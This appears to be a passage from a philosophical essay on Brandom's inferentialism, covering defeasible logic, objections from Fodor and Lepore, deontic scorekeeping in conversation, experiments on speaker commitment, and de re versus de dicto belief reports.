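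Brandom also uses incompatibility to distinguish a claim about the world from a claim about who may make it. Whenever someone can properly say "The swatch is red", she can also properly say "I can now properly say that the swatch is red". If meaning depended only on when people may assert a sentence, these two would be hard to tell apart. But "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with the second sentence and compatible with the first. So although Brandom explains content in terms of commitments and entitlements, a claim about colour is not a claim about anyone's commitments or entitlements. The argument assumes that people treat these sentences as compatible or incompatible in this way. It shows that a practice of holding one another to account can contain objective claims, but not how a practice comes to contain them.

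### Reasons that a further premise can spoil

Entailment by this definition is what logicians call monotonic, meaning that if p entails q, then p together with any other premise also entails q. This follows from Brandom's assumption that a set of incompatible claims stays incompatible whatever one adds to it. For example, "Wulf is a dog" entails "Wulf is a mammal", so anything incompatible with his being a mammal is incompatible with his being a dog. By the assumption, it is also incompatible with his being a dog raised by cats. "Wulf is a dog" and "Cats raised Wulf" together therefore still entail "Wulf is a mammal". The same reasoning applies to every entailment and every added premise.

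Most everyday reasons lack this property. "The match stays unlit" is incompatible with "The match lights", but compatible with someone striking a dry, well-made match, since the room might have no oxygen. So by the definition, striking the match does not entail that it lights. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom shows how easily added premises can defeat such an inference and then restore it. A struck match will not light in a very strong electromagnetic field. It will light if it is also inside a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks such fields), unless someone has removed the oxygen. Adding the premise "and nothing interferes" would do little to protect the inference, because nobody can list everything that might interfere, and without a list the premise means little more than "unless it doesn't light".

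Porello (2010), in *Incompatibility Semantics from Agreement*, concludes that Brandom's formal theory cannot account for inferences of this kind. He says the same of resource-sensitive reasoning, in which a premise may no longer be available once it has been used. For example, if a coin can buy tea and can buy coffee, it doesn't follow that it can buy both. Brandom could answer that the match is an example of entitlement-preserving inference, which he distinguished from entailment from the start. But then entitlement-preserving inference, which covers most of the reasons people give one another, has no formal theory.

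### A logic for defeasible reasons

Hlobil and Brandom (2024) start instead from good implications among ordinary sentences, and do not require these to hold when premises are added. They write Γ |~ Δ, where Γ and Δ are sets of sentences. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), an exposition of their book, explains this as meaning that it is incoherent to accept everything in Γ while rejecting everything in Δ. The *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* gives a version closer to Brandom's earlier terms, in which nobody can be entitled to commitments to do both. When Δ is empty, Γ |~ Δ means that the sentences in Γ are jointly incompatible.

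The stock might contain

it's a cat |~ it has four legs

without containing

it's a cat, it has lost a leg |~ it has four legs.

To this the logic adds rules for "not" (¬) and "if" (→), with A and B standing for any sentences:

- Γ |~ A, Δ if and only if Γ, ¬A |~ Δ
- Γ, A |~ Δ if and only if Γ |~ ¬A, Δ
- Γ, A |~ B, Δ if and only if Γ |~ A → B, Δ

The rules for "not" let a sentence move from one side of an implication to the other by gaining or losing a negation. The rule for "if" turns an implication into a sentence. Because "It's a cat" implies "It has four legs", speakers may assert "If it's a cat, then it has four legs" without any premises. Before they had the word "if", they could draw the inference or refuse to, but they could not state it, deny it or give reasons for it.

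If a speaker learns that the animal has lost a leg, she can no longer use the rule to derive "If it's a cat, it has four legs". "It has lost a leg" implies that conditional only if "It has lost a leg" and "It's a cat" together imply "It has four legs", and they don't. If she asserts the conditional anyway, "It has four legs" does follow from her premises, because by the rule this only requires that the conditional and "It has lost a leg" together imply the conditional. But others can now dispute the conditional and ask her to defend it, because she has asserted it. Similarly, someone who has to say "If he is German, then he is cruel" exposes an inference that "Boche" had concealed. Streed (2015), in *Brandom's Expressive Conception of Logic*, considers it unusual to find the significance of logic in what it lets people say rather than in its certainty or its power to extend knowledge.

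A logical word meant to state existing inferences must not add new ones. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. Together, the rules let one infer any sentence from any other. Nuel Belnap replied that a new logical word must not license new inferences among sentences that don't contain it. "Tonk" fails this test, but the rules for "if" and "not" pass because they only fix which implications hold among sentences containing those words. Slides from Topos Institute (2025) include Belnap's condition in a description of the ideal logic, which would also be able to state any set of implications, even one in which good inferences cannot always be chained together.

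Chains do in fact fail in the new theory. Suppose that they never did, so that whenever Γ |~ A and Γ, A |~ B, it was also true that Γ |~ B. Then one could argue as follows:

1. cat |~ four legs (from the stock)
2. cat, four legs, lost a leg |~ four legs (the conclusion is among the premises)
3. cat, four legs |~ lost a leg → four legs (from 2, by the rule for "if")
4. cat |~ lost a leg → four legs (chaining 1 and 3)
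5. cat, lost a leg |~ four legs (from 4, by the rule for "if")

Line 5 is the implication that was meant to fail. Hlobil and Brandom keep the rule for "if" and give up chaining as a general law. Mathematicians can still rely on chaining because they define their terms so that it holds. Elsewhere, a reasoner who combines several good steps has to check that the conclusion still follows, which people do not usually do. Topos Institute acknowledges that the need for this check also makes the logic harder to compute with.

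Under the rules for "not", "It's a cat" is incompatible with "It doesn't have four legs", because it implies "It has four legs". This incompatibility, like the implication, is defeasible: it disappears if someone adds that the cat has lost a leg. The result is still awkward, because a person who sees a three-legged cat in the street, without knowing what happened to it, seems entitled to say "It's a cat, and it doesn't have four legs". A defender could say that what she sees supplies further premises, or that, given the incompatibility, she only has to explain herself. The second answer is more natural, but it weakens the definition of incompatibility, on which commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to the other.

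The logic also takes as given which implications are good. It relies on Brandom's account of how people hold one another to their commitments to explain why the relation |~ holds between "It's a cat" and "It has four legs", so Hattiangadi's worry about whether that account can explain norms at all applies to the formal work too.

### Whether two people can mean the same

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised two objections to theories that identify meaning with inferential role, and applied them to Brandom in "Brandom's Burdens" (2001) and a later paper. One is that such theories make meaning holistic. Suppose Ana believes that dogs are descended from wolves and Ben does not. From "Wulf is a dog" she would infer that Wulf has wolves among his ancestors, and Ben would not. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "dog". Any two people disagree about something,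 and beliefs are connected with one another, so it is hard to see how two people could mean the same thing by any word. Ben could then never contradict Ana, and whenever Ana changed her mind about dogs, she would also change what she meant by "dog".

Brandom sides with W. V. Quine, who in 1951 attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He therefore cannot say that the inference from "dog" to "mammal" belongs to the meaning of "dog" and the one to "descended from wolves" does not. In *The Pragmatics of Inferential Content*, Hinzen argues that this position has a drawback. Rudolf Carnap identified the content of a sentence with its deductive consequences only. Brandom lets inductive inferences confer content as well, so on his account, Hinzen argues, the content of a sentence depends on how people rationally change their beliefs.

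Inferentialists reply that content depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones a given person would draw. Brandom says a metallurgist understands the concept tellurium better than he does, because her training has helped her master inferences that he can only approximate. They can still use the same concept and be answerable to the same norms. Peregrin makes the same point by comparing words with chess pieces. A beginner and a grandmaster have very different ideas about what to do with a rook, but the rules make it the same piece for both.

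This answer works well for Ana and Ben if one of them is ignorant about wolves. It works less well when people disagree about the norms themselves. Chess players can look up how the rook moves, but there is no rule book for "dog", and on Brandom's account each participant keeps score by her own view of what follows from what. If one person treats "Whales are fish" as correct and another treats it as a mistake, they cannot settle what "fish" means by appealing to a norm they both accept. Brandom concedes that the same sentence can then have a different significance for each of them. He argues that they can still communicate if each can work out what the other's claim commits her to, and his theory of belief reports is meant to explain how they do this. Brandom therefore cannot give the simple explanation that people communicate by sharing a meaning, though the objection does not show that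 inferentialism makes communication impossible.

### How the contents of words combine

Fodor and Lepore also argue that meanings cannot be inferential roles because meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not. Meanings are compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. This would explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. But if brown cows were dangerous, although brown things in general were not and neither were cows, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would belong to the role of "brown cow" without coming from the role of "brown" or the role of "cow".

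Brandom replies in *Between Saying and Doing* that people can work out the content of new sentences without strict compositionality. On his account, a claim is incompatible with "not p" when it entails p. In the four-sentence language, "Wulf is not a mammal" is therefore incompatible with "Wulf is a dog", "Wulf is a cat" and "Wulf is a mammal". Working this out requires knowing what "Wulf is a dog" excludes, even though that sentence is not part of "Wulf is not a mammal". So the content of the negated sentence depends on more than its parts. But someone who knows the contents of all the sentences without "not" can calculate the contents of those with one "not", then those with two, and so on. If Fodor and Lepore thought that only compositionality could explain how finite speakers understand endlessly many sentences, they were wrong.

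The 2024 theory can deal with the brown cow directly. Implications there hold between sets of sentences, so the stock can already contain

it's brown, it's a cow |~ it's dangerous.

A premise of the form "A and B" does the same work as the two premises A and B, so the role of "It's brown and it's a cow" follows from the stock. One could even say that the role of "It's brown" includes what it implies when combined with "It's a cow", and that the parts do fix the role of the whole. (Phrases such as "fake gun" need some other treatment, since a fake gun is not something that is both fake and a gun.)

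However, this moves the difficulty to how single words are learned. A child who has learned "brown" from bears and "cow" from a picture book understands "brown cow" the first time she hears it, even if she doesn't know that brown cows are dangerous. An inferentialist can say that she only partly grasps the public concepts, just as Brandom only partly grasps the concept of tellurium. But then she understands the new phrase by using a small part of each word's inferential role, and Brandom cannot say which part without reintroducing the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

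## What an assertion changes in a conversation

Two people who would draw different conclusions from the same sentence can still keep track of what each is answerable for. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Each participant updates her record of everyone's commitments and entitlements when somebody makes, challenges or withdraws a claim. Nobody has to write the record down or even think about it. Ben shows he has been keeping such a record when he sees Ana's car and says, "You said it was closed."

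### Updating the record

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, illustrates the procedure with Jill, who keeps a list of the claims Tom is committed to and marks the ones he is entitled to. When Tom says "Boysenberries are red", Jill adds this to the list, along with "Boysenberries are coloured", because she thinks anyone committed to the first claim is committed to the second. Then she looks for conflicts. If "Boysenberries are blue" is already on the list, she marks neither it nor "Boysenberries are red", since commitment to each rules out entitlement to the other. If nothing conflicts and she marks "Boysenberries are red", she may also count Tom as entitled to say that boysenberries are edible, provided she thinks their being red is a reason to believe it. Each change can have further consequences, so she has to go through the list again.

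Jill must also decide whether to accept Tom's claim and use it herself, which is a separate question from whether he is entitled to it. She might think he has excellent reasons and still not accept it, because she knows something he doesn't. Or she might think he is guessing and agree with him anyway, because she has seen the berries herself.

Jill always goes by the inferences she accepts, whether or not Tom accepts them. This makes sense for commitments, since she wants to know what he is answerable for and he may have overlooked some of it, but it makes less sense for entitlements. Suppose an astronomer knows that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, and a stargazer who doesn't know this is entitled to say that Phosphorus is bright. The astronomer thinks this also commits him to the claim that Hesperus is bright. Brandom holds that inferences which preserve commitment also preserve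 entitlement, so the astronomer has to count the stargazer as entitled to say that Hesperus is bright, even though he may have no evidence for it. MacFarlane thinks this greatly strains the connection between entitlement and evidence. Brandom could avoid the result by giving up the general principle, which the preface paradox already made doubtful.

The rule for removing entitlements also has a problem. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety can fly, drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and return to it on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that Brandom can explain how a person loses this entitlement but not how she gets it back. The difficulty lies in the definition of incompatibility. If commitment to "Tweety is a penguin" rules out entitlement to "Tweety can fly", the jetpack makes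 no difference, because she is still committed to Tweety's being a penguin. The logic in Hlobil and Brandom (2024) lets a further premise undo an incompatibility, so it can allow for the jetpack. But a scorekeeper who uses it can no longer check claims two at a time and has to consider all of someone's commitments together.

### Permission to use a claim and the duty to defend it

When Ana asserts that the bridge is closed, she gives Ben permission to use the claim and takes on a duty to defend it. Ben may repeat the claim and reason from it, and if anyone objects, he can refer them to her. She has to defend it only if someone challenges it, and most speakers never have to.

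The permission would be of little use without the duty, because if Ana could say whatever she liked at no risk, Ben would have no reason to treat her word as better than a rumour. Psychologists who study communication have reached a similar conclusion without relying on Brandom. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) takes up the argument that people accept a message more readily when the speaker commits herself to it firmly. Commitment can help people decide what to believe only if speakers lose something when they turn out to be wrong. Otherwise everyone would be as firm as possible about everything, and listeners would stop paying attention to firmness.

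Brandom's scorekeeping account explains who is responsible to whom for a claim that has passed through several people. If Ben hears from Ana that the bridge is closed and tells his brother, Ben is committed to the claim too, and his brother may hold him responsible for it. Ben can refer his brother to Ana, but this only helps if Ana can defend the claim. If the first person in a chain made the claim up, nobody becomes entitled to it by hearing it from the person before them. The same is true in a circle of gossips who can only cite one another.

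### Why most claims go unchallenged

If people had to justify every claim before they were entitled to it, and could justify it only by making another claim, nobody could ever become entitled to any claim. Brandom avoids this regress by holding that listeners usually count a speaker as entitled to what she says until someone gives them reason to doubt it. Some claims hardly ever need a defence, such as "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers", which are Brandom's examples in *Making It Explicit*. People can question even these, but they would need some justification for doing so.

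This arrangement needs a rule about what counts as a challenge. Otherwise, a child could deprive everyone of entitlement to their claims by answering every statement with "Why?" In Brandom's simplest version, someone challenges a claim by asserting another that is incompatible with it, which she may then have to defend in turn. But this is too strict for ordinary conversation. When Ben asked Ana how she knew that the bridge was closed, he asserted nothing incompatible with what she had said, and it would be strange if she owed him no answer. A more natural rule would also count a question as a challenge when the person asking has a reason to ask, such as needing to get someone to hospital. People would then sometimes disagree about whether a question deserved an answer, as they do now.

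Ana can meet a challenge by giving a reason, such as having seen the barrier, or by referring Ben to the person who told her. If she can do neither, she ought to withdraw the claim. She is then no longer committed to it, or to anything she was committed to only because of it. Withdrawing a claim may also restore other entitlements, as MacFarlane notes. If Tom takes back "Boysenberries are red", Jill may again count him as entitled to say that they are blue.

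### A conversation among three people

Suppose Ana and Ben are talking in the street with another neighbour, Chloe. Ben believes the bridge carries the only road to the hospital. Ana and Chloe know that a second road, through a tunnel, opened last month. Chloe has just walked across the bridge but hasn't mentioned it. The table shows what each of them has on record after each turn. A tick means the person is entitled to the claim, and "hospital cut off" stands for "Nobody can drive to the hospital".

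| Turn | Ana's record | Ben's record | Chloe's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana: "The bridge is closed." | Ana: closed ✓ | Ana: closed ✓, hospital cut off ✓; Ben: closed ✓, hospital cut off ✓ | Ana: closed ✓; Chloe: open ✓ |
| 2. Ben, phoning his brother: "The bridge is closed." | Ana: closed ✓; Ben: closed ✓ | No change | Ana: closed ✓; Ben: closed ✓; Chloe: open ✓ |
| 3. Chloe: "It's open. I've just walked across it." | Ana: closed; Ben: closed; Chloe: open ✓ | Ana: closed, hospital cut off; Ben: closed, hospital cut off; Chloe: open ✓ | Ana: closed; Ben: closed; Chloe: open ✓ |
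| 4. Ben: "I had it from Ana." | No change | No change | No change |
| 5. Ana: "Then I was wrong. There was a barrier this morning, but they must have taken it away." | Ana: open ✓; Ben: closed; Chloe: open ✓ | Ana: open ✓; Ben: open ✓; Chloe: open ✓ | Ana: open ✓; Ben: closed; Chloe: open ✓ |

After the first turn, Chloe counts Ana as entitled to a claim that Chloe rejects. She can do this because incompatibility concerns the commitments of a single person. Chloe is committed to the bridge being open, so she can't adopt Ana's claim, but for all she knows, Ana has good evidence that is out of date. Ana has to produce that evidence only when Chloe speaks up.

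Ben and Chloe also disagree about what Ana has committed herself to. Ben thinks she is answerable for the claim that nobody can drive to the hospital, because he thinks it follows from what she said. Chloe thinks she isn't. Both heard her correctly, and they agree well enough about what "bridge" and "closed" mean to understand each other. They disagree because they have different beliefs about the roads. The disagreement stays hidden because nobody mentions the hospital. If Ben had said, "So you think the hospital's cut off," Ana would have told him about the tunnel. He would then have removed the claim from her record and, more importantly, concluded that she had never been committed to it. This suggests that Ben was trying to get her commitments right, and was not just applying his own rules. But if the tunnel had turned out not to exist, Ana would have been answerable all along for the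 claim that the hospital was cut off, though she would have denied it. Whether Ben should then have said that she *believed* it was cut off depends on how one puts an attribution into words.

The fourth turn changes no ticks, but it changes who has to speak next. Ben passes the challenge to Ana by referring to her, and if she can answer it, both of them will be entitled to the claim. She can't, so she withdraws her claim, but that doesn't withdraw Ben's. As far as Ana and Chloe can tell, he is still committed to the claim that the bridge is closed, and now has nothing to support it. He has already privately accepted what Chloe said, but he still needs to say so and to call his brother again.

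### One shared score or many

Lewis compared conversation with baseball fifteen years before *Making It Explicit*, but he kept a single score for the whole conversation. It includes what the participants are taking for granted and how precisely they are speaking. In one of his examples, people who have let "Italy is boot-shaped" pass will probably also accept "France is hexagonal", while someone who objects to the first remark raises the standard for the second. Lewis also noticed that the score tends to adjust to make what people say acceptable, whereas a baseball score never adjusts to excuse an illegal move. If Ana says "My sister's at the hospital" and Ben didn't know she had a sister, he will usually start taking it for granted that she does.

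Robert Stalnaker describes the background of a conversation as common ground, which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation and recognises that everyone accepts. One can represent it as the set of possible situations in which all of it is true. Ana's assertion is a proposal to remove the situations in which the bridge is open. Chloe rejects the proposal, so those situations stay in the set. Everyone now takes it for granted that Ana *said* the bridge was closed, and they could work out from this what she is answerable for. But Stalnaker's theory does not describe how they do so, which is what most interests Brandom.

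Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher and computer scientist, came closer to Brandom in *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted to know when someone in a debate has contradicted herself, so he gave each speaker a public store of the statements she stands by. A statement goes into the speaker's store and, unless the listener objects, into the listener's too. Hamblin did not require a store to be consistent or to contain everything that follows from its contents. So Ben could not add the claim about the hospital to Ana's store just because he thought it followed from what she said. He would have to ask her whether she accepted it.

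| | What it records | Records for three speakers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | What the participants presuppose, how precise they are being, what is most prominent | One score | Who is answerable for which claim |
| Stalnaker | What everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation | One common ground | Entitlement; who stands by a claim that others reject |
| Hamblin | The statements each speaker stands by | Three stores | Entitlement; disagreement about what is in a store |
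| Brandom | What each participant takes each participant to be committed and entitled to | Nine records | Standards of precision and other features that are nobody's commitment |

These theories can be combined. For example, the linguist Donka Farkas and the computer scientist Kim Bruce proposed a model in 2010 with a common ground, a list of each speaker's public commitments, and a "table" for questions the participants have not yet settled. Brandom's version is worth its extra complexity when people disagree about what somebody is answerable for, but we don't need nine records to explain why Ben accepts that Ana has a sister.

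Linglib, a software library that gives formal definitions of theories in linguistics, implements scorekeeping with a separate record for what each participant attributes to each other participant. It can combine the records to produce something like Stalnaker's common ground, though according to its documentation this loses information, including all the entitlements. Unlike Brandom's account, Linglib's version works out a person's further commitments from the inferences that she herself acknowledges. Ben would therefore be wrong to add the hospital to Ana's list, whatever the truth about the tunnel. That seems fairer to Ana, but it would also let her escape any consequence she refused to acknowledge, and Brandom made attribution basic to prevent this.

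Computer scientists who design programs that exchange messages have a more practical reason to use commitments. In the late 1990s, Munindar Singh criticised standards that defined such messages by what the sending program believed and intended. A company usually cannot inspect another company's program, so it could not check whether that program followed such a standard. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead, which anyone can compare with what the program later does. Rodger Kibble later drew on Brandom to develop models of dialogue in which agents' claims are commitments that others can challenge.

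### Is keeping score the same as inferring?

Brandom often argues for explaining meaning through inference rather than truth on the grounds that inferring is something people do, while representing the world is not. A theory based on inference should therefore be easier to connect with how people use language. This argument appeals to pragmatists, who think a theory of meaning exists to explain how people properly use words, but MacFarlane argues that it gives them no reason to choose inferentialism.

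One of his replies is that asserting, like inferring, is something people do. Truth is in some sense a standard for correct assertion, just as validity is in some sense a standard for correct inference. A theory based on truth can therefore be connected with use in much the same way as one based on inference. Davidson held such a theory and was also a pragmatist. He explained truth, belief and preference together by their role in making sense of what people say and do.

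MacFarlane's more surprising reply is that Brandom's own theory has little to do with inferring. Suppose Jill takes "Boysenberries are red" to commit Tom to their being edible. As long as she counts him as committed to the first claim, she ought to count him as committed to the second. But it does not follow that Tom should *infer* that they are edible. He may know that they taste foul, and decide that he was wrong about the colour.

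The score also doesn't depend on how Tom came by a claim. Players in Brandom's game face the same sanctions for a commitment they aren't entitled to, whether they reasoned their way to it or blurted it out. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can defend it by saying that the apple is a red Winesap, even if he never drew that inference and doesn't see why it supports his claim. The defense works as long as the scorekeeper thinks it supports the claim. MacFarlane concludes that inferring has "no official place" in inferentialism.

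A juror might vote to convict out of prejudice and then recite good evidence when asked for her reasons. The score would show her as entitled to her verdict, yet most people would think something was wrong with how she reached it. Brandom can say that the other jurors may rely on the evidence she cites, whatever moved her. That seems right about the evidence, but someone who wants to know *her* reason for convicting also needs to know what moved her. Scorekeepers could also record what each person bases her claims on, though the simple version of the account has no place for this.

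Scorekeeping is supposed to connect Brandom's theory with practice, and MacFarlane asks how close the connection is. He distinguishes two kinds of pragmatism. The weak kind holds that words such as "incompatible" get their significance from their relation to practice, while the strong kind holds that one can define them entirely in terms of what people ought to do or may do. A theory based on truth, such as Davidson's, can satisfy the weak kind, so only the strong kind would give a pragmatist a reason to prefer Brandom's.

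To satisfy this requirement, Brandom would have to say what a person committed to p is committed to *doing*. She can't be committed to asserting p, because she would then also have to assert the infinitely many claims that follow from it. She might be committed to showing, if challenged, that she is entitled to her commitment to p, but that explains the commitment in terms of itself. Laurier's doubts about comparing commitment with obligation concern the same problem. People know what it is to be obliged to pay taxes, but it is much less clear what it would be to be obliged to the claim that frogs are amphibians.

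MacFarlane suggests that commitments are more like strikes in baseball, which are not themselves duties or permissions, though three of them oblige the batter to leave. He imagines players who never use the word "commitment" and instead follow a rule book for writing sentences in the red and yellow columns of a notebook. If a sentence is in someone's red column but not in her yellow one, the others may penalise her. The players would be playing Brandom's game, but nobody would think that having a sentence in one's red column was the same as having to do something.

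Brandom can still begin with the scorekeeper. On his account, attributing a commitment means, at least to begin with, being ready to impose a sanction. So Jill attributes to Tom a commitment to p if she considers herself entitled to penalise him unless he is entitled to that commitment. Penalising is something people do, but the explanation also mentions Tom's entitlement to the commitment. Someone would have to explain, without relying on the notion of commitment to p, what it is for Jill to attribute that entitlement. MacFarlane does not claim that this is impossible, but he says that without such an explanation pragmatists have no compelling reason to abandon theories based on truth.

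A defender of Brandom could say that people learn the concepts of commitment and entitlement together, as they learn "strike" and "out" by watching baseball. This is plausible, and enough to make the game intelligible. But it does not satisfy the strong kind of pragmatism, and Davidson could equally say that people learn the concepts of truth and belief together. Brandom would then lose an argument for preferring his theory, though he could still be right that people keep score.

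### What people hold speakers to

In the bridge example everyone says exactly what they mean, but often a listener must also work out which claims a speaker has made. Suppose Ben asks whether he can drive to the shops and Ana replies, "There's a barrier across the bridge." She has implied, but not said, that he can't. Grice called this an implicature. If she says, "It's a nuisance that the bridge is closed," she presupposes that it is closed, because she treats this as already settled.

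Philosophers disagree about how far a speaker is responsible for what she implies. As Mazzarella and colleagues report, Elizabeth Fricker thinks that only an explicit statement brings full and undeniable responsibility, while Jörg Meibauer thinks that deliberately implying something false is lying. A story adapted from Grice makes Meibauer's view attractive. Mary fears that her husband is having an affair, and her friend Susy tells her, "I saw your husband with a woman the other day at the cinema." Susy knows the woman was his sister. Susy could insist that she never meant to suggest an affair, and her literal words would be consistent with that, but Mary is unlikely to believe her.

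The story also shows that scorekeepers need more than the consequences of a claim. A man's going to the cinema with a woman is hardly a reason to think he is having an affair. Mary reaches that conclusion by asking why Susy would tell her this in reply to that question. She infers it from Susy's *saying* it, and to do that she needs some idea of what Susy intended. Brandom starts with public commitments instead of intentions, but here the listener seems to need the intention to find out what the commitments are. He could reply that the commitments depend on what a competent listener may take Susy to be conveying, whatever she privately intended. This reply fits the example, since Susy's protests don't clear her.

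Mazzarella and colleagues tested how people treat speakers who turn out to be wrong. For their first experiment, they recruited 291 people online and wrote four workplace stories. In each story, two speakers gave the participant the same information in different ways, and the participant typed a message to a third character based on it. The participant then learned that the information was false and had to choose which speaker to punish and which to trust in future. One condition compared a confident speaker with an unconfident one. The others compared stating the information with presupposing it, stating it with implying it, and implying it with presupposing it. In the conditions with an implying speaker, the researchers used an extra question to exclude participants who had not noticed the implication.

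Participants were significantly more likely to trust the speaker who had implied the false information than the one who had stated or presupposed it. They held speakers about equally accountable for stating and presupposing it. Refusing to trust someone next time is the sanction Brandom describes for breaking a promise, so the experiment measures something close to what he has in mind. But because participants had to choose between two speakers who were both wrong, their choices show who lost more trust, not how much either lost. The speaker who implied the false information may still have been answerable for it. Participants may also have thought she was less sure of it and blamed her less for that reason.

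Researchers explain the difference in at least two ways. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) describe one view on which listeners have to work out an implication, and so share the responsibility for it. On another view, a speaker may be just as committed to what she implies, but listeners can usually tell more easily what she is committed to when she says it outright. In Brandom's terms, the first view is a claim about the speaker's commitments, and the second is about other people's ability to attribute them. Both views predict that people will be more lenient towards a speaker who implied something than towards one who said it outright, so asking people whom they would trust can't easily separate the two.

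Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, found less of a contrast when they asked about promises. In three studies, they varied whether a speaker stated or only implied what she would do, and how far the listener was going to rely on it. They conclude that people hold speakers to what they mean and not simply to what they say. Whether people thought the speaker was committed depended strongly on how much the promise mattered to the listener, when both speaker and listener knew that it mattered. Suppose Ben says he has no other way of getting to the station on Friday, and Ana answers, "I'm driving past at nine." Most people would expect her to stop for him.

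These results are compatible with those of Mazzarella and colleagues, since there is less doubt about what a speaker meant when her listener has made his needs clear. They might also show that knowingly letting someone rely on you creates part of the commitment. Either way, to work out a speaker's commitments, a scorekeeper has to consider what she knew about her listener as well as her sentence.

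Vullioud and colleagues, whose 2017 studies supplied the method, found that confident speakers lost more trust than unconfident ones when they turned out to be wrong. They lost the most when people had believed them because of their confidence, rather than for another reason such as their competence. Listeners seem to keep track of how firmly a speaker commits herself, but in Brandom's basic model she is either committed or not. *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* argues that the model cannot explain assertive speech acts that carry other degrees and kinds of commitment. It proposes to explain them by differences in force, an idea it takes from J. L. Austin.

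Some of these cases are easy for Brandom. "The bridge is probably closed" can express a full commitment to a weaker claim, and Ana need not take it back just because the bridge turns out to be open. But "I'd guess the bridge is closed" and "I swear the bridge is closed" put forward the same claim. They differ in how good a defence Ana owes Ben and how much he may blame her if the bridge is open. Putting the claim on her list, with or without a tick beside it, doesn't record that difference. Brandom could let scorekeepers record how strong a defence each claim calls for, but they would then need rules for how that strength carries over when one person relies on another's word. If Ana guesses that the bridge is closed and Ben swears to it on her word, his brother should be able to complain that Ben gave a stronger assurance than he got from Ana.

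## Reporting what another person believes

When Ben put "Nobody can drive to the hospital" on Ana's record, he didn't tell anyone. If he had told Chloe, "Ana believes the hospital's cut off," Ana could have objected that she believes no such thing. He needed a way to say what Ana is answerable for without suggesting that she would put it that way herself. Brandom thinks people face this choice of words whenever they report a belief, and that the choice explains what it means for a belief to be *about* something.

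### The lawyer and the witness

In Brandom's example, a defence lawyer tells the court that one of his witnesses is trustworthy, and the prosecutor says, "He believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The defence lawyer protests that he believes the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor agrees, and adds that the man who just testified is a pathological liar.

The prosecutor's sentence can be read as a de dicto or a de re report. A de dicto report gives a belief in terms its holder would accept, and Brandom writes it with "believes that". A de re report picks out what the belief is about in the reporter's own terms, and he writes it with "believes of... that". The prosecutor's sentence is false when read de dicto, but true when read de re if the witness really is a liar. Ordinary English lets her leave the reading ambiguous, which she may prefer to do in front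 of a jury.

The two kinds of report differ in whose commitments allow a change of words. Suppose the defence lawyer also thinks that the witness is the caretaker of the building where the crime took place, and the prosecutor thinks he has never worked there. She can make all of these reports:

| The prosecutor's report | What licenses the wording | Whose commitment that is |
|---|---|---|
| He believes that the man who just testified is trustworthy. | He said so in these words. | The defence lawyer's |
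| He believes that the caretaker is trustworthy. | The man who just testified is the caretaker. | The defence lawyer's |
| He believes of the man who just testified that he is trustworthy. | There is such a man, and the defence lawyer's claim was about him. | The prosecutor's |
| He believes of a pathological liar that he is trustworthy. | The man who just testified is a pathological liar. | The prosecutor's |

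She cannot infer from the last report that "He believes that a pathological liar is trustworthy". That would be true only if the defence lawyer accepted that his witness is a liar, and then he would presumably stop vouching for him. To rebut the last report, he has to show that the witness is honest. Insisting that he would never say such a thing is not enough, because she isn't offering the words as his.

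A report is also an assertion, so the prosecutor is responsible for it. When she says that her opponent believes the caretaker is trustworthy, she is responsible only for describing his belief correctly. When she says that he believes this of a pathological liar, she attributes one commitment to him and undertakes another herself, that the caretaker is a pathological liar. A judge who thought the caretaker honest could accept the first report and reject the second, although both describe the same belief.

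This analysis doesn't need the word "of" to name a special link between a mind and a thing. *A deflationist theory of intentionality?* (2008) compares it with deflationist theories of truth, on which, roughly, to call a claim true is to endorse it, not to ascribe some deep property to it. Brandom can accept the objection that the lawyer's belief was about the witness before anyone reported it, because he is explaining what people do when they say what a belief is about, and their saying it need not make it so. A harder case for him is one where the witness has a twin, and the lawyer interviewed one brother and then heard the other testify. Two reporters may disagree about which man the lawyer trusts. To settle it, they will ask whom he met and whom he remembers, but neither fact appears in the rules for exchanging one term for another.

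The same distinction applies to the hospital, although there Ben wanted to attribute a further claim to Ana, not just redescribe the bridge. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to a critic, Brandom describes scorekeepers as keeping two sets of books on each person. One contains what follows from the person's claims as she sees it, and the other contains what really follows, according to the scorekeeper. Ben should not have said "Ana believes that the hospital is cut off", which belongs in the first book. He could have said "What Ana told us means that the hospital is cut off", and he would have been wrong only because of the tunnel.

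### What each report is for

Chloe's grandmother mentions that the old mine has flooded. Chloe knows that the new road to the hospital runs through a tunnel in the mine, but her grandmother has never heard of the tunnel. Chloe can therefore report, "She believes of the hospital tunnel that it's flooded," and conclude that an ambulance should take the bridge. To use what her grandmother told her, Chloe has to restate the belief in terms that connect with her own beliefs.

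From the de dicto report, "She believes that the old mine has flooded", Chloe learns what her grandmother would accept as a reason. Her grandmother will tell children not to play at the mine. But once somebody has told her that there is a tunnel, she may well recommend it to a driver who asks the way to the hospital. If Chloe wants her grandmother to give different directions, Chloe must first tell her where the road goes, because beginning with "As you know, the tunnel's flooded" won't work.

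Someone who could make only de dicto reports would understand why other people say what they say, but would learn little from anyone who described things differently. With only de re reports, they would learn a great deal but find people baffling. The de re report about the grandmother, for example, implies that she sends drivers into a tunnel she believes to be flooded. Brandom thinks communication consists largely of moving between the two perspectives.

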